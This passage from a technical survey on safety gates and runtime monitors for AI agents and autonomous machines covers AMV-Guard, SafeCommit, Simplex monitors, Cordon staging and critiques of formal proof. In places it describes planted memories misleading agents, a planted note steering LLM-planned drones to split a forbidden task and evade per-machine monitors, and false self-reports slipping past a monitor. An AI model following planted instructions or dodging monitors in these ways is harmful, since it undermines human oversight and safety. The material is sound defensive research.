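| AppWorld: fixed checks | 8.42% | 10.50% | 30.50% | 59.47% | 2.66 |
| AppWorld: AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 10.00% | 28.00% | 57.37% | 2.09 |

On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard let through none of the harmful actions and all of the safe ones, and its checks cost 34 per cent less than fixed checks. Wang and colleagues built the tests by taking situations in which the agent was about to act on its memory and changing the environment without telling it. Five of the eight kinds of test case, and one version of a sixth, change a fact that the action depends on. Two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful by design. In ordinary use, the agent's memories are presumably wrong much less often, so these results are a poor guide to how much harm AMV-Guard would prevent. The training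 cases also contained the same kinds of change as the test cases.

The end-to-end harm rate of 7.03 per cent is 45 of 640 episodes. In 40 episodes, the agent's first proposal was already the wrong action or misread what the user wanted, and the gate's own score excludes these. A gate that checks whether the phone number is current can't correct a message the user never wanted to send. The column for completed tasks can also include harmful episodes. When the agent always proceeds, more than a third of the episodes must be both completed and harmful.

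The gate also passed no harmful actions with two other language models, but it reduced the agent's usefulness more with one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That agent completed 70 per cent of its tasks with AMV-Guard and 77 per cent without any gate, and end-to-end harm was 15.8 per cent.

On AppWorld, harmful executions fell from 36 to 15 of 190, and completed tasks fell from 71 to 56 of 200. The reduction in harm is fairly clear, but the uncertainty ranges for completed tasks overlap. Only part of the method applied, because each action had one combined premise and one combined check. Checking everything did badly, completing only 11 per cent of tasks, and the gate still passed a harmful action in 6.3 per cent of cases.

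Another experiment varied only the size of the loss, with the action and the memories unchanged. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 per cent of the high-loss cases. No high-loss case ended in a harmful action, but 64.2 per cent of the medium-loss cases did, almost as many as under a policy that never checked. So the protection depends on the loss figures the gate is given. Where no tool or policy supplies them, a person has to set them by hand, and if a figure is too low, the gate won't check the action.

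### Finding the premises of unfamiliar actions

A gate can check a premise only if the premise is on its list. Wang and colleagues measured how well AMV-Guard lists the critical premises, those that would change the outcome if they were false, when the tools or wording differ from the training cases.

| Setting | Critical premises found | Cases in which the gate passed a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
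| Familiar tools | 100% | 0% |
| New family of tools | 95.9% | 8.2% |
| New domain | 92.5% | 15.2% |
| Unstructured language | 95.0% | 10.1% |

The percentages in the last three rows fit 13, 24 and 16 missed premises out of 318. The gate passed the same numbers of harmful actions in 158 cases per setting, so each missed premise seems to have let one through. With new tools, the rules alone found only about an eighth of the critical premises, and the language model found nearly all the rest. With unstructured language, the system misjudged how the action depended on a premise in almost two out of five cases.

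### Safe in every plausible world

AMV-Guard weighs costs, but no theorem bounds how often it causes harm. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a gate with such a bound. The gate keeps a set of *plausible worlds*, the ways things might be given the agent's memory, observations and tool replies. It certifies an action only if the action is safe in every one of them.

In the paper's example, an agent must delete temporary files and then send a note saying it has finished. Its memory contains a folder marked as disposable and an approved email address. Both entries may still be correct, but the folder may now hold shared results, or somebody may have planted the address. While all three possibilities remain plausible, the agent can't get a certificate for either action. Checking who owns the folder and whether its path now leads elsewhere could rule out the possibility that it holds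 shared results, and looking up the address in a directory could rule out the possibility that it was planted. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not rule out either.

The gate builds its set in four steps:

1. Rules propose a limited number of worlds from the evidence, if necessary with the help of a language model.
2. A program removes any world that contradicts hard evidence, such as an impossible timestamp.
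3. Each remaining world gets a score for how badly it fits the evidence. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off so that the set contains the true world with a probability of at least 1 − α.
4. The program merges worlds in which exactly the same actions are safe, because the differences between them can't affect the certificate.

A separate safety map specifies which actions are safe in each possible world. If no action is safe in all of them, the gate picks the probe expected to rule out the most worlds that block action, relative to the resources it uses. If no probe is useful enough, the agent waits, hands over to a person or gives up.

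The proof of the limit is short. If the set contains the true world, a certified action is safe in the true world. An unsafe action can therefore get a certificate only if the set has left out the true world, which happens with a probability of at most α. This assumes that somebody proposed the true world in the first place. Let β be the probability that nobody did. Then

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

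Calibration data can limit α but can't reveal worlds that nobody thought of. In AMV-Guard, the same weakness appeared as missed premises. Unlike AMV-Guard, SafeCommit needs no figure for the loss, but when an address might be wrong, it blocks sending the printed documents as firmly as sending the valuable item, unless the safety map counts a lost envelope as safe.

### What probing adds in the simulator

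Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in their own simulator, without a language model. Each episode had three to six worlds, three possible actions, and probes that always returned the truth. The memories were outdated, contradictory or planted, or an old permission no longer applied. The target α was 5 per cent, and the true world was always among those proposed. The results are averages over ten runs of 4,000 episodes each.

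| Policy | Unsafe actions per 100 episodes | Proceed rate | Unsafe actions per 100 actions | Tasks completed | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported world | 41.2 | 100% | 41.2 | 58.8% | 0 |
| One random probe, then act | 4.8 | 100% | 4.8 | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| Abstain when the evidence conflicts | 19.2 | 67.3% | 28.5 | 48.1% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5 | 47.2% | 5.3 | 44.7% | 0 |
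| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6 | 100% | 2.6 | 97.4% | 0.55 |

Without probes, the certificate kept harm low mainly because the agent declined to act in more than half of the episodes. Allowing one probe raised task completion from 44.7 to 95.1 per cent. Much of the benefit came from probing at all, since one random probe followed by a guess already brought unsafe actions below 5 per cent. SafeCommit roughly halved that rate with slightly fewer probes. Its advantage was largest where records contradicted each other, with a rate of unsafe actions of 1.2 per cent, against 8.2 per cent for the random probe. With planted memories, the two rates were close, at 3.9 and 4.8 per cent.

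In a further test, Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of the proposals in some episodes. Unsafe actions rose to 6.2 per cent when it was missing in 5 per cent of episodes, and to 10.1 per cent when it was missing in 10.1 per cent. Both figures are within α + β but above the 5 per cent target. The agent never abstained in these runs, because the remaining worlds could all support the same wrong action, and no probe could restore a world that had not been proposed.

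### Risk per episode and risk per action

Without probes, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.5 per cent of episodes, half the permitted rate. But it acted in only 47.2 per cent of episodes, so 5.3 per cent of its actions were unsafe.

The guarantee allows this because it limits the probability that an episode ends in an unsafe action, and an episode in which the agent does nothing counts as safe. Dividing by the proceed rate gives the risk per action:

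P(unsafe, given that the agent acts) = P(unsafe action) / proceed rate ≤ α / proceed rate.

With a proceed rate of 47.2 per cent, the guarantee would have allowed up to 10.6 per cent of actions to be unsafe.

The risk per episode helps a company estimate how many accidents to expect from a given workload, but somebody about to rely on one certified action needs the risk per action. With probes, SafeCommit acted in almost every episode, so both figures are 2.6 per cent.

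On AppWorld, AMV-Guard cut harmful executions from 18.95 to 7.89 per cent of the 190 episodes, but it let the agent act in only about 109 of them. Of the episodes in which the agent acted, 15, or roughly 14 per cent, included a harmful execution. A large part of the improvement therefore came from the agent acting less often.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify the risk per action directly. This is harder to certify than the risk per episode because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of actions, is also uncertain. To avoid estimating the numerator and denominator separately, they assign each test case its loss minus α if the system acts and zero if it abstains. The average of these values is at most zero exactly when the risk per action is at most α.

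For SafeCommit without probes, with α at 5 per cent and a loss of 1 for each unsafe action, 1,000 episodes give 25 − 0.05 × 472 = 1.4, which is positive, so the policy fails. With probes the sum is 26 − 50 = −24, so it passes before any allowance for sampling error. Yu and Liu add that allowance and certify a minimum proceed rate, so that a system can't pass by hardly ever acting. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) is stricter about policies that never act. It defines their risk as infinite, so they can't get a certificate.

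### Does coverage survive repeated probing?

SafeCommit's limit requires the set to contain the true world with a probability of at least 1 − α when the agent stops probing. Akewar and Ranjan assume this without proving it. Standard conformal prediction guarantees it for a set computed once, at a point chosen in advance. But an agent that probes until it gets a certificate chooses its own stopping point, and sets that leave out the true world may be especially likely to yield a certificate.

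In the worst case, the errors add up. Suppose the agent computes one set before a probe and another after it, each with 95 per cent coverage. The first set leaves out the true world in 5 per cent of cases, and the agent acts on it without probing in all of those cases. In the remaining cases it probes, and the second set leaves out the true world in another 5 per cent of all cases. The agent has relied on a wrong set in 10 per cent of cases, although each set has the promised coverage. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that calibrating each stage separately does not in general control the chance of at least one error across the stages. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models that look up documents over several rounds before answering.

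SafeCommit's simulator avoids the problem because its probes always return the truth. An agent that rules out only the worlds these probes refute therefore never rules out the true one. The true world can be missing at the end only if it was missing at the start, so the probability of an error stays at α. The results fit this, since unsafe actions occurred in 2.5 per cent of episodes without probes and 2.6 per cent with them.

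Real probes make mistakes. If each of two probes has a 2 per cent chance of ruling out the true world, the limit rises from 5 to 9 per cent. If each is wrong one time in ten, like the checker in the worked example, the limit rises to 25 per cent. Planted memories are a particular concern because whoever planted a false address may also control the page the agent checks to confirm it.

The simplest fix is to split the permitted error in advance, for example 2 per cent for the first set and 3 per cent for the second. The chance of an error at either stage is then at most 5 per cent, wherever the agent stops. Zhou and colleagues similarly divide the error among rounds, in a way that lets easy questions end early.

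Li, Qiao and colleagues found a way to waste less of the permitted error. Suppose there are 99 held-out cases and one new case, and the error limit is 5 per cent. The two stages may together exclude five of the 100 cases. The first stage excludes the two with the worst scores. After the probe, the second stage scores the remaining 98 with the new information and excludes the worst three. The chance that one of the two stages excludes the new case's true outcome is exactly 5 per cent, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Two separately calibrated stages might exclude some of the same cases twice, which would waste part of the permitted error. The sets from this method are therefore never larger than those from a simple split. The method requires held-out cases for which the designers know what every probe would have returned.

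Another possibility is to calibrate the whole procedure, including the decision to stop. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that coverage still holds if that decision depends only on the question and the agent's own sampled answers. Each held-out case then goes through the same stopping rule and contributes one final score. This proof doesn't cover SafeCommit as it stands, because SafeCommit stops when its set is small enough for a certificate, and the size of the set depends on the held-out cases. The designers would first have to fix a stopping rule using other data.

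Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the sequences of probes an agent might make. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its derivation requires coverage given the particular chain of questions the system has asked, but it uses an average over sampled chains instead. Coverage may be much lower after an unusual line of questions.

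Repeated actions raise the risk further. An agent that takes 20 certified actions, each with a 5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action if the errors are independent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the designers could limit each action's risk to 0.25 per cent, but conformal prediction then needs at least 399 held-out cases before it can rule out any world. Each action may also change the world that the next certificate describes. Akewar and Ranjan suggest certifying again after every change, but leave open how to obtain a useful guarantee for a whole sequence of probes and actions.

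## Monitoring the premises and keeping a safe fallback

A premise that was true when an agent checked it can become false while the agent acts. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks the system as it runs and hands control to a fallback while there is still time to keep the system safe. A fallback is a simple action or controller, shown to be safe, that takes over when the main one can't be certified. For the robot in the corridor, the fallback is to brake as hard as it can until it stops.

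Nobody has to verify the complex main controller, because the safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and it holds whatever the main controller requests. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this proof doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after an update. A team can therefore replace a robot's neural network every week and keep the same braking proof. A proof gate has the same advantage, but it needs a new proof for every action, whereas a monitor often needs only a short calculation. The main controller still has to be good, since a robot whose planner keeps steering at walls would keep braking. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method should increase engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

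### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. It has a main controller built for performance, a fallback built for safety, a monitor, and a switch that selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

The monitor can't wait until the machine breaks the requirement. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking can save it. The switch therefore has to test whether the fallback would still work:

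The monitor should permit the next action only if, for every state consistent with the sensor reading, the fallback can still keep the system safe after that action.

Take the robot as before, moving at 2 m/s, with a sensor error of at most 0.4 m and a decision every 0.1 s. It reads 2.7 m. The true gap is then at least 2.3 m, and another step at the same speed uses up 0.2 m. That leaves at least

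2.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.1 m,

and the robot needs 2 m to stop, so the monitor permits the step. The lowest reading that permits it is 2.6 m. A request to accelerate, which takes a true gap of 2.41 m, would fail even at 2.7 m.

Suppose the next reading is 2.5 m. Another step might leave only 1.9 m, so the monitor switches to the brakes. Braking still works because the previous check guaranteed a gap of at least 2.1 m. The general proof repeats this argument. The machine starts in a state from which the fallback works, every permitted action leads to another such state, and when the monitor blocks an action, the fallback starts from a state where the last check guaranteed it would work.

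To test whether the fallback would work, engineers can compute the whole set of recoverable states in advance, as the braking formula does for the robot, or the machine can simulate the fallback before each step. The simulation only has to run until the machine reaches a state in which it can safely remain. For a ground robot that means standing still, and for an aeroplane it may mean circling in clear airspace. Simulation suits complicated machines and changing surroundings, but it gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

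The calculation can easily be too cautious. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover. If they can prove recovery only from gentle manoeuvres, the monitor has to interrupt all the others, including many that are safe.

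The program that plans the fallback can itself be unverified if the machine checks each plan. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which a neural network or other opaque program proposes an escape route at every step. The machine stores the latest route that passed the check and follows it if the program later fails to find a new one.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. Without one, the monitor might return control after a single step of braking, because the robot is now slower and needs less room. The robot would then lurch between driving and braking. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the machine to stay under the fallback for a minimum time, long enough to become stable.

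### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail to intervene when it should (a missed detection) or intervene when there is no danger (a false alarm, which leads to a nuisance activation).

As long as the error bound holds, the robot's monitor has no missed detections, but it does have false alarms. If the true gap is 2.9 m and the sensor reads 2.5 m, the robot brakes, though it could safely have taken four more steps. This can happen at any true gap between 2.2 and 3 m. But if the sensor breaks the bound and overstates the distance by 0.7 m, a true gap of 2 m gives a reading of 2.7 m. The monitor then permits another step, and even if the robot brakes right after it, the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

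Assuming a smaller error would reduce false alarms but make a missed detection more likely. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this trade-off by comparing lifts with aircraft. A lift door should almost never fail to detect a person, and if it reopens without cause, people can take the stairs. If an aircraft's safety system takes over from the pilot without cause, it interrupts the mission, and the pilot may switch it off. This danger shaped the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters.

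Even rare false alarms are a nuisance when decisions are frequent. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would stop it three or four times an hour. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, add that needless corrections can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe.

### Watching the assumptions themselves

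The robot's switching rule assumes that each distance reading is within 0.4 m of the true gap, and a second monitor can check for evidence against this premise. In one step towards a stationary wall, the true gap shrinks by 0.2 m, so if the premise holds, the reading can fall by at most 1 m or rise by at most 0.6 m. If the reading jumps from 2.7 to 3.5 m, at least one of the two readings was off by more than 0.4 m, and the robot should brake without waiting to find out which. The robot can also compare its actual deceleration with the expected 1 m/s² whenever it brakes, which would reveal a wet floor.

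Hobbs and colleagues describe similar *failure monitors* for aircraft and other machines. These check for sensors that have stopped sending signals, values outside a reasonable range, and out-of-date readings. An *interlock monitor* checks a different premise, that the fallback is safe to use now. For example, if a robot is physically attached to another machine, a sudden evasive manoeuvre could damage both.

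These tests can show that a premise is false but not that it is true. If the sensor always overstates the distance by 0.7 m, successive readings still fall by 0.2 m as they should, so the jump test doesn't detect the error.

### An aircraft that stops, slows down or continues

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), an early study, shows how a monitor can combine such evidence for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and an ordinary controller uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft must stay within 2 m of the centreline.

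Their monitor estimates the probability that the aircraft is really within those 2 m. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probabilities of hidden quantities as observations arrive. The inputs are the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the output of a detector for images unlike those in the training data. When the detector flags an image, the monitor stops relying on it to estimate position. The monitor also predicts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead.

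If the probability of being more than 2 m off reaches 30 per cent, the monitor treats the requirement as broken. Engineers chose this threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. Another simple model estimates how likely the aircraft is to run off the side, and the system then commands the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue.

Asaadi and colleagues used a flight simulator to compare the monitor with the neural network's own distance estimate under conditions new to both. They tested two versions of the network, trained in different light and weather. In the table, "missed" is the share of positions beyond 2 m that went undetected, and "false alarms" is the share of acceptable positions wrongly flagged.

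| Network and conditions | Network alone: missed | False alarms | Monitor: missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 7:30 a.m. | 5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| First, clear, 10:15 a.m. | 13% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| First, overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 15% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 a.m. | 80% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 99% | 0% | 1% | 20% |

The monitor was most useful in the conditions where the network performed worst. Under an overcast midday sky, the second network missed almost every departure from the safe strip. The monitor caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged one in five good positions. At 11:45 on a clear day, the monitor missed a fifth of the departures. Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" and call the validation incomplete.

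If the 30 per cent threshold were the only check, an aircraft would pass even when the model gave no information about its position. The model divides the runway's width into nine ranges, seven of them within the 2 m limit. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread its probability evenly over the ranges when the inputs are unlike the data it was built from. The estimated chance that the aircraft is outside the limit is then two in nine, or 22 per cent, which is below the threshold.

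### Why two verdicts are not enough

A monitor needs a third verdict, "unknown", to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of safety or danger. If it can report only "safe" or "unsafe", it has to report a broken sensor either as "safe", as if the corridor were empty, or as "unsafe", even though a loose cable may need a different response from a real danger.

The system can then decide what to do about the missing evidence. In the design by Duracz and colleagues, a monitor on a drone near a no-fly zone can let the drone continue, correct its course or request more data, such as a satellite position fix. The drone makes this request, a probe, only if it has power to spare. The robot may have no time for a probe. After a reading of 3.1 m, it can drive three more steps without a new reading, because the gap will still be at least 2.1 m, but it has to brake before a fourth.

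*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tests the third verdict in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Three drones and a ground vehicle, each with a language model as planner, may observe an area but may not assemble a full intelligence profile of one protected facility. An adversary plants a note instructing the planners to divide the job. One machine records coordinates, another takes pictures, a third identifies communications equipment and the fourth maps access routes. Each stays within its own limits, so the monitors on the individual machines detect no violation. Together, the four machines break three mission rules, which cover the intelligence profile, total radio emissions and entry to a restricted zone.

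A central monitor that combines the reports can detect all three violations if it receives them. Kekatos and colleagues compared a best-effort monitor, which evaluates whatever reports arrive, with an evidence-aware one that also tracks which reports should have arrived. They ran the mission without faults, then with one message lost, and then with one drone jammed.

| Monitor | No fault | One message lost | One drone jammed | Silent false all-clears |
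|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-effort | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 cleared | 1 detected, 2 cleared | 3 |
| Evidence-aware | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The evidence-aware monitor and the best-effort monitor detected the same six of the nine violations. For the other three, the evidence-aware monitor reported "unknown", while the best-effort monitor reported that all was well. A commander who knows that a verdict is missing can hold the mission or send another drone.

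Every report carries a number, so the monitor can detect a lost message from a gap in the numbers. A clock at the mission's base ticks once a second whether or not anyone reports, so the monitor can also detect when a drone stops reporting. Removing the number check brought back the single false all-clear for the lost message, and removing the clock brought back the two for the jammed drone.

The clock needs a time limit, which brings back the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With a limit of 2 seconds, the monitor wrongly flagged a drone as silent about 2.9 times per mission. With 5 seconds, it made this mistake about once every two missions and detected real jamming after about 4 seconds. With 10 seconds, it raised no false flags but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming.

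When evidence is missing, the monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown" but keeps any violation it has detected. This is sound for a rule such as the emissions budget, because further reports can only add to a total that is already too high. It is less clearly sound for rules with exceptions. For example, a machine may enter the restricted zone with prior authorisation. If the authorisation message is lost, a permitted entry looks like a violation, and "unknown" would be the better verdict.

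Kekatos and colleagues describe their tests as controlled experiments on the design, not a measure of accuracy in the field. They also assume that every machine reports honestly or not at all. In a side experiment, the machines reported emitting 800 bytes, within their budget of 900, and only an independent radio receiver revealed that the true total was 1,200.

### What the monitor and the fallback take for granted

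The receiver worked because it didn't share a source with the reports it checked. Many monitors lack this independence. If the robot's planner and monitor read the same range sensor, an error of 0.7 m affects both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore calls for an analysis of everything the two channels of a Simplex system share, including sensors, power, processors and timing. It also calls for evidence that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

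The fallback's premises can fail just when it is needed. On the wet floor the robot needs 2.5 m to stop, but the monitor is still set for a dry floor and permits another step at a reading of 2.7 m. Stopping may also leave the job unfinished. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems prevent collisions and similar local harms, but don't check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

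Monitors are programs, so they can contain bugs. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles, and a compiler turns them into C code. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to prove that each monitor's C code behaves as its Copilot source specifies. While testing the tool, they found several errors in the compiler, including one that made the sign function return 1 for zero instead of 0. The proof doesn't show that the engineer specified the right condition to monitor.

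### Staging and undoing software actions

A software agent usually has no equivalent of brakes, since stopping halfway through a task may leave a flight booked without a hotel. Its closest fallback is to undo what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some, such as renaming a file, have an exact inverse. Others are irreversible, because nothing can make up for them or the remedy is too burdensome.

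Several systems prepare to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that it can revert them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit the recovery path only after the fact. This is a serious gap under the Simplex rule, because the agent should know before it acts that the undo will work.

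*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead delays the effects of an agent's actions. The system treats a whole task as one transaction, a group of steps that take effect together or not at all. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, and the system holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end, the system checks the task as a whole, then either applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox, or discards everything.

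Checking the whole task can reveal harm that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to colleagues based on the summary. Each step is routine, but *Cordon* records which results derive from which, so it can trace the message back to the key even if the message does not contain the key.

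Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while *Cordon* stopped all 45. Because Cordon's designers also wrote the workflows and the rules, this result mainly shows that it works on the kinds of harm they had in mind. In five separate tests of failed tasks, Cordon restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds.

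Staging has drawbacks. If the family's travel agent has to know whether the hotel has a room before it books the flight, it can't leave the hotel request in the outbox until the end. Facts also change while actions wait, so a room that was free when the agent drafted the booking may be gone when the system releases it. The final check therefore has to recheck the premises as well as the plan.

An agent can't roll back a message it has sent. It can send a correction, but the recipient has already read the original. Chen and colleagues promise automatic recovery only for local changes that pass through their system, and keep records of released actions so that people can try to repair the damage. *Parallax* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee of reversibility to what the system controls, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it. An agent can book a hotel with free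 cancellation on a premise that is only likely to be true, as long as it can still cancel in time. The premises for emailing a passport scan have to be true when the agent sends it, because the agent can't take the scan back.

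## The objection that a proof covers the model and not the world

The fallback that was set for a dry floor, the payment register that left out a fee and the set of plausible worlds that didn't contain the true one all failed because someone had described the world wrongly. Sceptics have argued since at least the 1980s that better proofs can't remove this kind of failure, because a proof about a computer never covers the world in which the computer acts.

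### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report. The system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

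His argument starts from how people build software. The designers first form a model of the problem, which keeps some details and drops the rest. Every model has to do this, since nobody could work with one that kept everything. The designers then use the model's terms to write a specification, which states what the system should achieve, and a program, which states how. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program also satisfies the specification. It therefore compares two texts that both leave out whatever the model leaves out. But the system acts in the whole world, including details the model may omit, such as the fact that the moon reflects radar. Smith would call what the proof shows "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

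His simplest example is a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B, so that A × B = C. For 14, the designer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which also satisfies the specification. When the designer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program returns −1 and −14. A trial run exposes this mistake at once, but gaps in the specification for a refrigerator take longer to find. A buyer may specify a temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a volume of half a cubic metre and a limit of 200 watts, and never think to require solid walls. The buyer would also have to specify proper use, because a hot toaster inside the refrigerator would break the temperature requirement. These are failures of adequacy, unlike the radar's false report, which was a failure of fidelity.

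Smith extends the argument to simulators, which programmers also build from a model, so simulated runs test the software against that model and not against the world. Much of the evidence for certified decisions comes from simulators, including the camera-based landings, the taxiing aircraft and SafeCommit's outdated and planted memories. Still, Smith's claim is a little too strong. A simulator that contains more than the proof's model can reveal a false premise, as when simulated glare revealed sun angles at which the landing system failed. But it can't reveal problems caused by something its programmers didn't think to include, such as the moon.

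Part of Smith's case is out of date. He wrote that researchers could verify programs of at most several hundred lines, while the missile defence system then under discussion would need ten million. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, but his argument about models doesn't depend on a program's length.

Smith accepts that human reasoning also rests on partial models, and he would be just as uneasy about a person who had seconds to decide whether an attack was real. He suggests using treaties to slow weapons systems down. For software in general, he puts most trust in a record of reliable use in the actual setting, and calls a proof "at best added insurance". Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, later made a similar case in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification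 can show only that two formal models are consistent.

### What a turnstile has to do with a landing

Michael Jackson, a software engineer, spent much of his career on the gap that Smith describes, and treated it as something engineers can work on. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes software for a zoo turnstile. The zoo requires that the number of people who enter never exceeds the number of coins paid. But the computer can't observe anybody entering. It receives one signal when a coin goes in and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier.

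Two facts about the turnstile connect these signals to the requirement. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so nobody enters without pushing first. And nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. The computer can therefore lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes has reached the number of coins, which gives

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The right-hand inequality depends on the program and the lock, while the left-hand one depends only on the turnstile and the visitors. If a child climbs over the barrier, entries can exceed coins even though the program worked correctly.

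Jackson and Zave strictly separate statements of what the customer wants the machine to bring about from statements of what is true of its surroundings whatever the machine does. Only the second kind can serve as a premise, and observation must be able to contradict it. For example, two pushes with no entry between them would refute the first fact about the turnstile. Jackson and Zave also assert nothing about what happens if the computer sends two lock signals in a row, because they don't know whether the second would have no effect or break the mechanism. They ignore the time a signal takes to travel along the wire, which they consider reasonable for a turnstile. Treating that delay as negligible is also a premise, because with a long enough delay the next visitor could push before the lock closed.

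An airliner's computer must similarly infer whether the aircraft has landed. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describes a flight from Frankfurt whose crew had been warned of wind shear and approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that the left landing-gear leg didn't compress enough for the computer to register a landing. As a result, the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) and the thrust reversers deployed about nine seconds late. An aircraft rolling at 70 m/s would cover 630 m in that time.

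The computer used the compression of the landing gear legs to determine whether the aircraft was on the runway. This relied on the premise that an aircraft on the ground compresses its legs, which was false for nine seconds. A proof that the software always released the spoilers once the legs were compressed would have been valid throughout the accident.

### Would better provers close the gap?

The same dispute has returned in AI safety. Some researchers want advanced AI to be provably safe, meaning that a powerful system could act only with a proof that its actions meet a safety requirement. For many of the dangers that concern them, the proof would have to cover effects on the physical world as well as on software.

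Critics reply that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules that a prover could use, and that even with such rules, a proof about a particular laboratory would need accurate initial data on everything relevant in it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that one group of proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentions that the role of much human RNA is still unknown. The speaker welcomes using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

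Supporters of provable safety accept many of these points and concede that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of real difficulties. But they expect much more powerful adversaries within a decade, against whom looser engineering may not be enough. They also expect AI systems to become far better at proving theorems, translating informal statements into formal ones, and producing verified software and hardware.

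Even if all of this is right, it mainly makes it easier to show that a model satisfies a requirement. A faster prover can't establish what else reflects radar. An AI system could help test the premises by searching for situations in which one would fail, and it might well find cases that people miss. Its search would still be limited to possibilities that it could represent and had some reason to consider.

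How much this matters depends on the subject. Inside a computer, the trusted side can often make a premise true, as the kernel does for a packet filter. Smith similarly expects models to do best in "systematic" domains, where people have clearly defined the objects and rules beforehand, such as warehouse inventories, and much worse in conflict negotiations or wherever the outcome depends on what people intend. By that standard, a payment ledger is a much better subject for a proof than a family's wishes for its holiday.

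### What 104 papers state about their premises

If the sceptics are right, the most dangerous assumptions concern the link between a machine and its surroundings, which for robots, cars and aircraft is mostly sensing. Li and colleagues examined how often researchers state such assumptions. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on machines controlled by software. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. To find the assumptions, they looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that".

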